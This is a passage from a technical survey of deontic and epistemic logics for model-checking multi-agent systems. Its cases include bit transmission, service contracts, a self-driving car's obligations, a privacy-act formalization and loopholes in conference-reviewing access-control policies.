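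Despite the letter O, Lomuscio and Sergot warn against reading O_i φ as "it is obligatory for i that φ". For example, the bit always has a value, so O_R(bit = 0 ∨ bit = 1) is true, but R has no duty to give it one. They also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Lennart Åqvist. If you ought to know that your wife is committing adultery, many logics of "ought" imply that she ought to be committing it, because people can only know what is true. The inference is harmless if "ought" refers to correct states, because it then means only that whatever an agent knows in all correct states is true in all of them.

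O_i φ also does not depend on the present state. It concerns all the green states of the model, so it is true in every state or in none, and if true it stays true even when i breaks the protocol. A proof of O_R φ therefore shows what holds if R behaves correctly, but it is no evidence that R will do so.

Lomuscio and Sergot (2002), in *The bit transmission problem revisited*, add a controller C that monitors the channel and blocks any false acknowledgement. After an acknowledgement, S knows, on the assumption that C is functioning correctly, that R has the bit, whatever R does. The safeguard in the door and robot examples was outside the model. Here it is an agent with its own red states, and the checker can determine which results depend on it. The assumption that C works correctly may be easier to justify for a small controller the designer has built than a similar assumption about a receiver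 somebody else supplies.

### How MCMAS checks these formulas

Working through even such small examples by hand is slow and error-prone. Raimondi and Lomuscio's model checker MCMAS does it automatically. They describe how it works in *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking* (2005). The user writes a text file that lists each agent's local states, which of them are green, its actions, its protocol and the rules for changing its local state, with the formulas at the end.

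MCMAS first turns every state into a string of bits. An agent with n local states needs log₂ n bits, rounded up. S needs two bits, the faulty R needs three for its six local states, and the channel needs two, so a global state takes seven bits. The agents' joint actions take another five.

A set of states then corresponds to a Boolean function that is true for exactly the strings in the set. MCMAS stores this function as an ordered binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit after another. Raimondi and Lomuscio use a ∧ (b ∨ c) as an illustration. We can apply it to the faulty receiver if we ignore the value of the bit and reduce the seven bits to three:

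- a: S has received an acknowledgement.
- b: R has the bit.
- c: R is red.

The function is then true in exactly those reachable states where S has an acknowledgement. A full decision tree for it would test a once, b twice and c four times. But many parts of the tree are identical, and some tests make no difference to the result. Merging the former and deleting the latter leaves three tests:

| Test | If false | If true |
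|---|---|---|
| a | not in the set | test b |
| b | test c | in the set |
| c | not in the set | in the set |

To find out whether S knows that R has the bit, the checker looks for states in this set where b is false. It finds those where R is red and has received nothing. Since S cannot tell the states in the set apart, in none of them does it know that R has the bit. For K̂_S^R, the checker looks for states in the set where both b and c are false. It finds none, so the conditional claim is true.

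To find where K_i φ is true, MCMAS computes the states where φ is false, then finds all the states that agent i cannot tell apart from at least one of these, and returns the remaining reachable states. It handles O_i and K̂_i^j the same way, but uses the relation that defines each operator instead of indistinguishability.

First, however, the checker has to find the reachable states. It uses the same kind of loop as in the oxygen tank example, but works forwards from the initial states until the diagram no longer changes, which means it has reached a fixed point. The operators for time also need such loops, and so does common knowledge (everybody knows φ, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on). Each round operates on whole diagrams, so MCMAS never has to go through the states one at a time. At the end it compares the diagram for the formula with the one for the reachable states.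 If they are the same, the formula is true throughout the model.

The local states and actions of the faulty protocol allow about 2,000 combinations. Raimondi and Lomuscio estimate the size of the whole model, including the relations between states, at about four million. The diagrams had only about a thousand nodes, and checking a formula took 0.05 seconds on an ordinary 2004 PC.

They also mention temporal model checkers that have used decision diagrams on systems with around 10⁴⁰ states. The method may still fail on other systems of that size, because some Boolean functions have exponentially large diagrams whatever order one tests the bits in. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) accordingly lists decision diagrams as one of several remedies for state-space explosion, which also include abstraction and bounded model checking. Bounded model checking searches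 only runs up to a certain length, and Woźna, Lomuscio and Penczek (2004) tested it on the same faulty protocol.

### Seven services and a contract

*Towards verifying contract regulated service composition* (Lomuscio, Qu and Solanki, 2008) applies MCMAS to a larger example, a contract between seven parties. A client orders software from a principal provider, which combines its own components with those of a second provider. A testing agency tests the result, an insurance company insures it, a hardware supplier delivers a machine, and a technical expert installs the software on it. Both providers must send progress updates twice. The client must pay the principal provider after each update and may request changes only before the second round.

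Lomuscio and colleagues list eleven kinds of breach. Three of them have a remedy. A provider that skips an update can pay a penalty, and a client that requests changes too late can pay one or withdraw the request. There is no remedy for the other eight, which include the client failing to pay, the testing agency failing to send its report, and the hardware never arriving.

A compiler colours the states automatically, using two descriptions of each party in WS-BPEL, a standard language for business processes that use web services. One description covers everything the party can do, and the other covers only what the contract allows. The compiler turns both into automata and looks up every transition of the contract version in the full version. It colours the initial state and the target states of these transitions green, and all other states red.

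Because the colours belong to states, the compiler can miss a breach. Suppose a client that skips a payment ends up in the same state as one that has paid. A permitted transition leads to that state, so it is green, and the missing payment isn't recorded in the model. Breaches therefore need states of their own, like those marked f in the receiver. Lomuscio and Sergot mention colouring whole runs instead of states but do not pursue it.

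The model had about a million global states. MCMAS encoded it with 134 Boolean variables: 49 for the current state, 49 for the next state and 36 for the actions. It checked 25 properties in about 24 seconds, using 34 megabytes of memory.

The compiler itself generates two kinds of property: that a party can stay green until its process ends, and that it can reach a given red state. All of these properties were true, so each party can keep to the contract, and all eleven breaches can happen. These results are unsurprising, because the designers had written both the correct behaviour and the breaches into the descriptions, but a false property would have exposed a mistake in the model.

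The properties that Lomuscio and colleagues added by hand are more informative. One is that whenever the principal provider is in a green state, it knows the contract can still end successfully. This is false, because the software may fail its tests even if the provider has met all its obligations. For a similar reason, it is false that the provider knows all seven parties can stay green until delivery.

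MCMAS has no real-time clock, so the model represents a deadline in the contract as an arbitrary choice between meeting it and missing it. People also had to translate the contract from ordinary language into WS-BPEL. With the compiler, they don't have to list the green states by hand, as was necessary for the bit transmission model, but a person still decides what counts as correct.

Wrongly marking a state as red is harder to notice and more dangerous than wrongly marking one as green. If a designer marks (ε, f) as green, the conditional claim about acknowledgements turns out false, and the designer will probably look for the reason. But O_i φ concerns only the green states, so it gets easier to satisfy the fewer of them there are. If a designer marks an acceptable state as red, the checker will skip it and may report that φ holds as long as i behaves correctly, even if φ fails in that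 state.

### Reparation and blame

In a deontic interpreted system, each fault belongs to one agent from the start. Since (ε, f) is a local state of R, the fault is R's. It can be less clear who is at fault when two agents have to do something together. Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, define a contract language for this situation. There are two parties, and at each step each of them attempts some actions. An action succeeds only if both attempt it. The basic clauses for a party p and an action a are:

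- O_p(a), an obligation: both parties attempt a.
- F_p(a), a prohibition: at least one party does not attempt a.
- P_p(a), a permission: if p attempts a, the other party does too.

Here O_p does stand for an obligation to act. In the door and robot examples, a permission concerned only what its holder may do, but P_p(a) requires the other party not to interfere.

Contracts can also contain reparations, written C ▶ C′. The clause C′ takes effect after a violation of C, and the contract is broken only if the parties violate C′ as well. Kharraz and colleagues give the example of two factory robots that have to lift packages together. When robot 0 detects a package, the clause O_0(lift) ▶ O_0(lift) applies, which allows a second attempt if the first lift fails. If robot 0 tries to lift twice and robot 1 does nothing either time, both obligations fail and the contract is broken.

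Robot 0's obligation was violated, although robot 0 did all it could and the lift failed because of robot 1. Kharraz and colleagues therefore define blame separately from violation, to identify the party responsible. They also count the violations each party has caused, which allows different runs to be compared.

For model checking, the contract is translated into an automaton that recognises violations, so nobody has to label the states by hand once the contract is in the formal language. But the automaton can be exponentially larger than the contract, and checking time grows with the square of the automaton's size. The language also covers only two parties, so it could not express the contract between the seven services as a whole.

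## A self-driving car: what it ought to do and what it may do

In the cases so far, somebody writes the obligations down, as when a designer marks the correct states of a receiver or two parties agree on a contract. Obligations can also follow from values. If every possible future has a value, one can say that an agent ought to do whatever its best choices have in common. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) applies this idea to self-driving cars. A longer paper by the same pair, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), adds a working model checker.

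They use dominance act utilitarianism (DAU), a logic from the philosopher John Horty. It distinguishes between saying that a car will change lanes, that it can, that it sees to it that it does, and that it ought to. For example, a car that slides into the next lane on a slippery patch changes lanes but doesn't see to it that it does.

### Staying in lane or overtaking

A history is one complete course of events, and each history has a numerical value. A choice is the set of histories still possible once the agent has made it. The agent α sees to it that φ, written [α cstit: φ], if φ is true in every history in its choice.

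Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe a car behind a slower one. The car behind can stay in its lane, or overtake in the opposite lane and risk a head-on collision. They rank every history in which it stays in its lane higher than every history in which it overtakes. The values below fit that ranking and also depend on what an oncoming driver does.

| Oncoming driver | Car stays | Car overtakes |
|---|---|---|
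| Turns off | 7 | 4 |
| Comes on | 5 | 0 |

One choice dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. If a choice leaves several histories open in the same row, even the worst of them must be at least as good as the best history of the other choice. The choices that no other choice dominates are called optimal. Then

M, m/h ⊨ ⊙[α cstit: A] if and only if every optimal choice of α at moment m guarantees A.

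Here staying dominates overtaking, because 7 is more than 4 and 5 is more than 0. Staying is the only optimal choice, so the car ought to stay in its lane.

Now suppose the trip is urgent, and overtaking is worth 9 if the oncoming driver turns off. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are optimal, and the car ought to ensure only what both choices guarantee. It therefore has no obligation to stay in its lane, no matter how likely overtaking is to end in a crash, which is worth 0.

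An agent α is permitted to see to it that A if it is not obligated to see to it that ¬A, so P[α cstit: A] is defined as ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A]. The car may overtake with the 9 in the table, but not with the 4.

If it overtakes anyway, it comes to a new moment with new choices. The histories in which it returns to its own lane are now the better ones, so it ought to return. DAU therefore yields duties after a violation without a separate rule for each. But duties don't always carry over from one moment to the next. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give an example in which a car ought to make φ true at the next moment, but makes a bad choice in between and no longer has that duty when the moment comes. They prove that the duty does carry over if the car's choice was optimal.

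### Driving rules as obligations

Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology division, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly, and right of way is "given, not taken". A car changing lanes need not wait forever for a perfect gap. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalize these four rules but leave out two others, on limited visibility and on avoiding accidents, which they consider too vague.

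Even the first rule has more than one reading. Read as ⊙[α cstit: ¬collision], it no longer applies once a collision is inevitable, since no choice can then guarantee that there is none. Over a long drive, hardly any choice can guarantee that. The rule could instead mean that the car ought not to bring about a collision deliberately. DAU expresses this with the operator [α dstit: φ], which is true if α's choice guarantees φ and φ was not inevitable. This second reading is much weaker, because any choice that leaves some chance of avoiding the collision satisfies it.

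The right-of-way rule causes more trouble. Their first version is that each car ought to see to it that it does not proceed unless all the others have yielded. A car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding then ought to make all the others yield, which is unreasonable. They replace this with "if the car has not been granted right of way, it does not proceed", and add a group obligation to let somebody go first, so that traffic does not come to a standstill. But the new version is equivalent to "the car has been granted right of way or does not proceed", so by the same inference the sliding car ought to see to it that it is granted right of way.

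Their main criticism concerns accidents between other cars. Under RSS a car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and others. Yet a driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to brake too, and a third car to run into it. Let φ be such an accident. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take RSS to allow a car to refrain from refraining from φ, and in DAU that is equivalent to doing it:

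[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]] ≡ [α dstit: φ]

They conclude that RSS allows cars to facilitate accidents between others. The equivalence is sound, but [α dstit: φ] is true only if the car's choice guarantees the accident. Braking usually just makes an accident possible, because the drivers behind may react in time. The derivation therefore covers an extreme case, and the ordinary case needs an operator for making an outcome possible without guaranteeing it.

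### Checking a highway controller

To check obligations automatically, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas start from a transition system with a weight on each transition and a rule that combines the weights along a run into a value. If the weights are times to collision and the rule takes the smallest, a run is as good as its closest call. Other rules are a discounted sum and a long-run average. The procedure for a given state has four steps:

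1. For each available action, build a copy of the system in which every run begins with that action.
2. Compute the highest and lowest value of any run in each copy.
3. Discard each action whose highest value is below the lowest value of some other action. The remaining actions count as optimal.
4. Use an ordinary temporal model checker to test whether all runs of the remaining copies satisfy the formula. If they do, the obligation holds.

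Excluding step 2, the running time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions for a fixed number of actions per state, but exponentially with the length of the formula.

Step 3 compares whole ranges, while the definition of dominance considers each possible behaviour of the other agents separately. Suppose overtaking is worth 6 if the oncoming driver turns off. Staying would still dominate overtaking, since 7 is more than 6 and 5 is more than 0. But the ranges, 5 to 7 and 0 to 6, overlap, so the procedure would count both actions as optimal and find no obligation to stay.

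Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply the checker to a published controller for merging onto a highway and leaving it. If all cars use this controller, none collide. Their model also includes cars that don't use it, so a collision is possible after any action unless the car has already safely given up merging. They use the checker to confirm that the car can enter the highway, can reach the exit within four steps, and has at least one future without a collision.

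The obligation never to collide and the obligation not to collide in the next step both failed wherever a collision was possible. Neither result counts against the controller, because in DAU an agent has no obligation to achieve what depends on somebody else, and this car cannot stop a reckless driver from hitting it.

In a second model, the other car normally avoids collisions. The cars collide only if the controlled car does not yield at the entry and the other car drives aggressively. The table gives the results for the state in which the controlled car is about to pass the entry.

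| Property | First model | Second model, yielding weighted heavily | Second model, other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought not to collide in the next step | No | Yes | No |
| May drive assertively | Yes | No | Yes |
| May deliberately drive aggressively | No | No | Yes |

The "yes" in the first column is trivial. The car waits for right of way on every run from that state, so its waiting does not count as deliberate.

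The car can do the same things in the last two columns, and only the weights differ. The duty to avoid a collision disappears because the designer has made not yielding an optimal action. Such a check therefore tests whether the weights express the intended obligations. As Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out, it does not test whether the car meets them, which would also require showing that the car always takes an optimal action.

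### A privacy act and a duty to make amends

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a separate operator for "ought" because the obvious substitute in temporal logic fails. If "the car ought to stay in its lane" meant that it always stays there, no car could ever violate the obligation. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, goes further and argues that temporal logic might not be suitable for real-life norms at all. He invents a privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

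- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time. It then destroys the personal information unread. This excuses the violation of collecting the personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so the medical collection was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, and all agreed.

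Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for the court order and D for collecting medical information. Governatori writes prohibitions with "always not" and permissions with "eventually". For amends he adds an operator: φ ⊗ ψ is true on a run if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some time and ψ holds then or later. The act becomes

- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → F A
- N3: G ¬A → G ¬D
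- N4: F A → F D

All four are true on the company's run. N1 holds because the destruction follows the collection, and N2 holds because there is no court order. N3 holds because A happens, which makes its "if" part false, and N4 holds because A and D both happen. A checker would report that the company complied with the act.

He uses "eventually" because logicians usually define permission as the absence of an obligation to the contrary. If a prohibition means "always not", then permission means "at some time", which is "eventually". He concedes that the example refutes only this formalization, not temporal logic in general.

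Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that "A is permitted" and "A will happen" simply mean different things. N3 is wrong as well, since it places no restriction on medical data once A has happened. They leave out permission and sort the runs directly:

- Fully compliant: G (C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: F (¬C ∧ A) ∧ G ((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G (¬C → ¬D)
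- Violating: F (¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Every run belongs to exactly one of these classes. The company's run is violating, because it collects medical information without a court order. Alechina and colleagues mention details that neither side's formulas include: the act requires destruction before access, which could be written as "not read until destroyed", and a real law would set a deadline. The same three researchers later wrote *Modeling norm specification and verification in multiagent systems* (2018), which Galimullin and colleagues cite.

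Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that one could list the legal runs and derive formulas from them, but people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and the check would then always succeed, so we would learn nothing from it. His point about the check always succeeding does not apply here, because Alechina and colleagues derive their formulas from the act. A checker can test any company's procedures against these formulas, and many would fail.

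The first half is still true. The third section of the act makes one permission depend on another, but the formulas replace this with "no D without C", because somebody worked out that only a court order gives the permission. If parliament also allowed personal collection with the customer's consent, that person would have to notice that the medical clause changes too. So temporal logic can express which runs comply with this act. Governatori has shown only that translating the act clause by clause, with "eventually" for "may", gives wrong results.

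### Ensuring an outcome and leaving it possible

A permission can be ambiguous even in a logic that has an operator for it. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) gives the example of a new factory on a river. An older factory upstream may discharge up to 60 grams of a pollutant per day, and more than 100 grams in total kills the fish. If the new factory discharges 20 grams, its action ensures the fish's survival, because they survive however much of its allowance the older factory uses. If it discharges 60 grams, its action only admits their survival, meaning that they can still survive, but only if the older factory discharges 40 grams or less.

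The city now permits the factory to discharge any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". The limit is 40 grams if this covers every amount that ensures the fish survives, and 100 grams if it covers every amount that the fish could survive. Shi calls both permissions strong because they permit every action that meets the condition.

A weak permission requires only that at least one permitted action meets it. Suppose a contract obliges the factory to discharge at least 30 grams. Discharging 35 grams is then permitted and ensures that the fish survive. If the minimum is 50 grams, no permitted amount ensures their survival, though some leave it possible.

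Like the delivery robots, each agent in Shi's models has a set of permitted actions in each state, but it can still take the forbidden ones. To translate the four permissions into ATL, he splits each state so that it records which agents have just taken a permitted action. Let d_a mean that agent a has just done so, and let Agt be the set of all agents.

| Permission of agent a | Meaning | ATL formula |
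|---|---|---|
| Weak, to ensure φ | Some permitted action ensures φ | ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X (d_a ∧ φ) |
| Weak, to admit φ | Some permitted action admits φ | ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩X (d_a ∧ φ) |
| Strong, to ensure φ | Every action that ensures φ is permitted | ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X (φ ∧ ¬d_a) |
| Strong, to admit φ | Every action that admits φ is permitted | ¬⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩X (φ ∧ ¬d_a) |

Ensuring φ requires a to bring it about alone, while admitting φ requires only that all the agents together could do so. The split can multiply the number of states by 2ⁿ for n agents, but Shi also gives a direct algorithm that avoids this. Its running time is proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model.

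Without permissions, either ensuring or admitting would be enough, because an action admits φ exactly when it does not ensure ¬φ. The weak permission to admit φ cannot be defined in the same way, by denying the weak permission to ensure ¬φ. That denial means that no permitted action ensures ¬φ, so every permitted action admits φ, while the weak permission requires only one that does. Shi proves that none of the four operators is definable from the other three. For each operator, he gives a model in which formulas without it can pick out only certain sets of states, and a formula with it picks out a different set. The ATL formulas do not have this limit because they can refer to d_a directly.

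Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain P[α cstit: A] as meaning that the car can ensure A without violating any obligation. By their definition, however, it is true if some optimal choice leaves A possible, which is a weak permission to admit A. They treat the car as an ambulance and check whether it may reach the exit within four steps. The checker returns yes for the first model, even though a collision can follow every action there, so no action ensures that the ambulance reaches the exit. A designer who needs permission to ensure A can put the dstit operator inside P, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do for aggressive driving.

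### Ten miners and two shafts

In the overtaking example with the 9, dominance gave no obligation because each choice was better in one case. The Miners' Puzzle is a well-known example of this difficulty. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Water is about to flood the shafts, and there are only enough sandbags to block one. Each entry is the number of miners saved.

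| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

No row dominates another, so under DAU all three actions are optimal and the rescuer may choose any of them. But most people would say that the rescuer ought to block neither shaft.

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, gets this result with a logic that combines values and knowledge. Each possible world has a desirability, here the number of miners saved. An action's expected deontic value is the average desirability of the worlds the agent would consider possible after taking it. The agent ought to take the action with the highest expected deontic value. Blocking A gives (10 + 0)/2 = 5, blocking B also gives 5, and blocking neither gives 9.

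If two actions tie for the highest value, both are obligatory. A rescuer who had to block one of the shafts would therefore have two obligations and could meet only one. Under DAU, the rescuer would be free to block either shaft.

These obligations depend on what the agent knows. In Cignarale's second example, Alice can give a patient one of two drugs. The first almost always works, but never in patients with a certain allergy. The second works in 40 percent of patients. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy. Given what she knows, the first drug has an expected value of 50, and she ought to give it. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic, so the first drug's value is 0. If Alice knew this too, she ought to give the second drug, and Cignarale derives from this that Bethany ought to tell her.

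Conditional obligations are harder to express. The formula O_i(U, α | φ) is meant to express that agent i ought to do α under the condition φ, where U is the set of available actions. It is true if φ holds after α and α has the highest expected value. The condition does not change the expected values, so "the rescuer ought to block A if the miners are in A" is false while the rescuer does not know where they are. For a conditional obligation, DAU compares only the histories in which the condition holds, so blocking A is the only optimal action under the condition that the miners are in A.

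Cignarale also treats all the worlds an agent considers possible as equally likely, and leaves other probabilities to future work. In the puzzle this matters only if the rescuer is more than 90 percent sure of the right shaft, because blocking it then saves more than nine miners on average. For the car in a hurry, if the worlds are equally likely, staying in its lane has an expected value of 6 and overtaking 4.5, so it ought to stay. But if the chance that the oncoming driver turns off is greater than five in seven, the car ought to overtake, because that then has the higher expected value.

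## A conference reviewing system: permissions that combine and information that leaks

So far, somebody outside the system, such as an administrator or a legislator, has decided what the agents may do. In many computer systems, the users decide this for each other. The chair of a scientific conference appoints reviewers for each paper, a reviewer can pass a paper on to a subreviewer, and both can resign. Each step changes what somebody may read or write next. Even if all the users follow the rules at every step, they may still reach a situation the rules were meant to prevent.

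Dimitar Guelev, Mark Ryan and Pierre-Yves Schobbens began model checking such policies. Nan Zhang, Ryan and Guelev then developed the work at the University of Birmingham into a framework called RW (for "read and write"), with a tool called AcPeg. *Verification of Temporal-Epistemic Properties of Access Control Systems* (Koleini, 2011), a thesis supervised by Ryan, adds a faster tool, PoliVer, and a method for finding secrets that users can infer without reading them.

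### Rules for reading and writing

A state in RW is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as reviewer(p, a), "a is a reviewer of paper p". The policy attaches two conditions to each kind of fact. One determines who may read it and the other who may change it. Since these conditions refer to other facts, permissions depend on the state. For example, a user may read reviewer(p, a) if

pcmember(user) ∧ ¬author(p, user)

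so members of the programme committee can see who reviews a paper unless they wrote it.

Such a condition is easy to get slightly wrong. The RW policy that Koleini prints lets a chair appoint a committee member to review p if the chair is not an author of p, so the chair can appoint authors to review their own papers. His own version requires instead that the new reviewer not be an author of p, so a chair who has submitted a paper can pick its reviewers.

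A query consists of starting conditions, a coalition and a goal. The checker searches for a strategy that leads the coalition to the goal using only actions its members are permitted to take. It assumes that nobody else acts, whereas a strategy for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p in ATL has to work whatever the others do. The assumption suits a search for attacks, because an attack is worth knowing about even if somebody could have interfered. But when the checker finds no strategy, an outsider may still complete the attack unintentionally. To show that the goal can't be reached at all, the designer has to put all the users in the coalition.

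### Resign, read and return

Reviewers are supposed to form their own opinion before they see anyone else's. The policy in Koleini's thesis therefore lets a committee member read a submitted review of a paper she did not write, but if she reviews or subreviews the paper herself, she must submit her own review first.

Suppose Dana and Erik review the same paper, and only Erik has submitted his review. PoliVer finds a way for Dana to read Erik's review before she submits her own.

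| Step | Dana is a reviewer | Dana has submitted | Dana may read Erik's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Yes | No | No |
| Dana resigns | No | No | Yes |
| The chair appoints her again | Yes | No | No |
| Dana submits her review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After resigning, Dana is an ordinary committee member, so she may read the review. The rules that allow this are all sensible. Reviewers can resign, chairs can appoint committee members, and members who do not review a paper can follow the discussion of it. The chair belongs to the coalition in the query, but a real chair might reappoint Dana in good faith.

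Forbidding chairs to reappoint anyone who has resigned would not be enough, because Koleini's second method, described below, found a shorter route. A committee member who has never reviewed the paper reads Erik's review, the chair then appoints her as a reviewer for the first time, and she submits her own review. To block both routes, the system would have to record who has read which reviews and refuse to appoint anyone who has already read a review of the same paper.

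In another of Koleini's policies, for a company's staff records, managers can award bonuses only to employees who are not managers or directors. Two managers want one of them to get a bonus, which neither can arrange alone. PoliVer finds a strategy in which the first resigns as manager and the second then awards the bonus. The two cannot also arrange for the first to become a manager again, since only a director can appoint managers. But that result covers only what the two can do themselves. A director who is not working with them could still reappoint the first manager for an unrelated reason, and the manager would then have both the bonus and the job.

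### What the coalition knows so far

An attacker also needs to know which move to make. RW therefore searches through states of the coalition's knowledge instead of states of the system. For each fact, RW records whether the coalition knows the initial value, whether it knows the current value, and what the known values are. Members share everything they learn.

This gives seven possibilities per fact. If the coalition does not know the initial value, the current value may be unknown, true or false, which makes three possibilities. If it does know the initial value, it also knows the current one, because only the coalition changes anything. That adds four more possibilities, one for each combination of initial and current values.

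The coalition moves by either reading a fact or overwriting one. When it reads a fact, its strategy has to work for either answer. A member acts only if the coalition knows she has permission, and the search succeeds only when the coalition knows it has reached the goal.

All this takes a lot of computation. With three papers and four users, Koleini's conference policy has 104 facts, so the system has about 2 × 10³¹ possible states. If each fact had seven possibilities instead of two, there would be nearly 10⁸⁸.

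PoliVer searches only the states of the system. Like the algorithm for the oxygen tank, it works backwards from the goal, but it can also join two strategies. If one works when a fact is true and the other when it is false, PoliVer combines them into "if the fact is true, follow the first, otherwise the second". It then goes through the finished strategy from the start and tests whether some member of the coalition could have read the fact by the time of the choice. If nobody could, it marks the choice as a guess.

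Koleini illustrates this with a badly written password policy. Users with a certain permission may change the password. Users without it can set a flag that has the same effect, but only if they belong to two roles, A and B. Users can check whether they have the permission only while they are in A and not in B. PoliVer returns two strategies. In the first, the user joins B and then A, and has to guess whether to set the flag. In the second, he joins A first and can check his permission before joining B. Both strategies contain the same actions, but only the second gives the user the strongest level of ability from the door example, at which he knows that his strategy works.

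In RW, Dana still knows what is in Erik's review after she has lost permission to read it. PoliVer's saving means giving this up. A PoliVer goal such as "Dana can read the review" concerns a single state, so the query has to specify that Dana can first read the review and that she and the chair can then get her own review submitted. Alternatively, the designer can add a fact to the policy that records the reading. This is easier in PoliVer than in RW because one action can change several facts at once. When a reviewer resigns, for instance, the same step also removes her subreviewers.

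Koleini compared the two tools on five queries:

| Query | Size | AcPeg | PoliVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a chair make somebody a reviewer? | 3 papers, 4 users | 2.05 s, 18 MB | 0.27 s, 3 MB |
| Resign, read and return | 3 papers, 4 users | 0.46 s, 9 MB | 0.16 s, 7 MB |
| Can a user join and leave the committee repeatedly? | 1 paper, 3 users | 6.45 s, 60 MB | 0.52 s, 7 MB |
| Can two students become each other's teaching assistants? | 10 users | 20.44 s, 222 MB | 0.49 s, 7 MB |
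| Can two managers get one of them a bonus? | 6 bonuses, 12 users | 9.10 s, 102 MB | 0.80 s, 13 MB |

PoliVer was between 3 and 42 times as fast as AcPeg, partly because it keeps track of less. In the query about students, each additional user multiplied AcPeg's time by about 2.5 and PoliVer's by about 1.4. If that continued, ten more users would make AcPeg's check take about 9,500 times as long and PoliVer's about 29 times as long. Koleini notes that this query is not the worst case.

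If PoliVer finds no attack with three papers and four users, there could still be one that needs a fifth user. Koleini relies on the "small scope hypothesis", the idea that a high proportion of errors show up in small examples. Checking small examples is a reasonable way to look for faults, but it doesn't prove that a conference with two hundred users has none.

### A paper missing from the list

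Alice is on the programme committee and has submitted a paper to the conference. Bob is one of the reviewers. The policy hides the reviewers of Alice's paper from her, but it also contains two rules that seem harmless:

- Committee members can see how many papers each reviewer has.
- Committee members can see the list of papers assigned to each reviewer, except for papers they wrote themselves.

If Bob has five papers and Alice's list shows four, the fifth must be hers. With only two papers in the conference, Alice's paper p and another paper q, there are four cases:

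| Bob reviews | Number Alice sees | List Alice sees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Empty |
| p | 1 | Empty |
| q | 1 | q |
| p and q | 2 | q |

Alice sees something different in each case, so she always knows whether Bob reviews her paper. Without the column of numbers, she could not tell the first case from the second, or the third from the fourth. An author with two papers would learn slightly less. If one paper is missing from the list, she learns that Bob reviews one of hers, but not which.

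RW and PoliVer cannot detect this leak. They count a fact as known only if someone in the coalition has read or set it, and Alice never gets permission to read who reviews her paper. RW stores what the coalition knows about each fact separately, so it cannot combine the number with the list. Koleini points out that RW would miss even the simplest inference. If q becomes true whenever p does, a user who reads p should also know q, but RW does not count q as known to her. DynPAL, a policy language by Moritz Becker that can handle an unlimited number of users, cannot detect such inferences either.

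The operator K from epistemic logic catches them, because it refers to everything that is true in all the states Alice cannot tell apart. The requirement that she must not find out about Bob is

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (assigned ∧ reviewer(p, Bob) → ¬K_Alice reviewer(p, Bob))

where "assigned" means that all papers have reviewers. (Koleini writes AG for ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G.) In every reachable state where Alice sees one paper more in the number than in the list, Bob reviews p. So K_Alice reviewer(p, Bob) is true there, and the requirement fails.

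To check this, Koleini translates the policy into an interpreted system, the kind of model used for the bit transmission problem, and runs MCMAS on it. Each user's local state has to contain whatever she is currently permitted to read, and that keeps changing. He therefore gives each user two local variables for each fact. One records whether she may currently read the fact, and the other holds a copy of its value, which the model keeps up to date for as long as she may read it.

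The requirement fails, so Alice can learn Bob's role in at least one reachable state. Koleini also checks the formula without the negation before K and finds that it is true, so Alice learns his role in every such state.

Sometimes a policy has to guarantee knowledge instead of preventing it. A committee member should be able to find out if somebody changes her profile, so that she can trace improper changes. The formula is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (updated → K_a updated), where a is the member. Koleini reports that the conference system EasyChair did not have this property at the time, although he had not modelled EasyChair itself.

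### Hiding variables and putting them back

The extra variables make the models much larger, and the input file for MCMAS grows exponentially with the number of facts that users can know. Abstraction can help because most facts are irrelevant to any one question, but it is hard to tell which ones matter. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a technique developed by Edmund Clarke and colleagues, starts with very few facts and uses false counterexamples from the checker to decide which to add.

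One of Koleini's queries asks whether authors can ever become reviewers of their own papers. Alice is an author of p, and the formula is ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬reviewer(p, Alice). The method goes through these steps:

1. Hide every variable that the formula does not mention. Only reviewer(p, Alice) remains. Where a permission depends on hidden variables, the smaller model allows the action if any values of those variables would allow it. In the full policy, appointing Alice requires a chair, committee membership for Alice, and that she is not an author of p. In the smaller model, it requires nothing.
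2. Check the smaller model. It has just two states, and a single appointment leads from one to the other, so the formula is false. The counterexample is "somebody appoints Alice".
3. Test the counterexample in the full model. Starting from the real initial states, try every action that this one step could stand for. All of them require that Alice is not an author of p, but she is, so none is possible. The counterexample is spurious.
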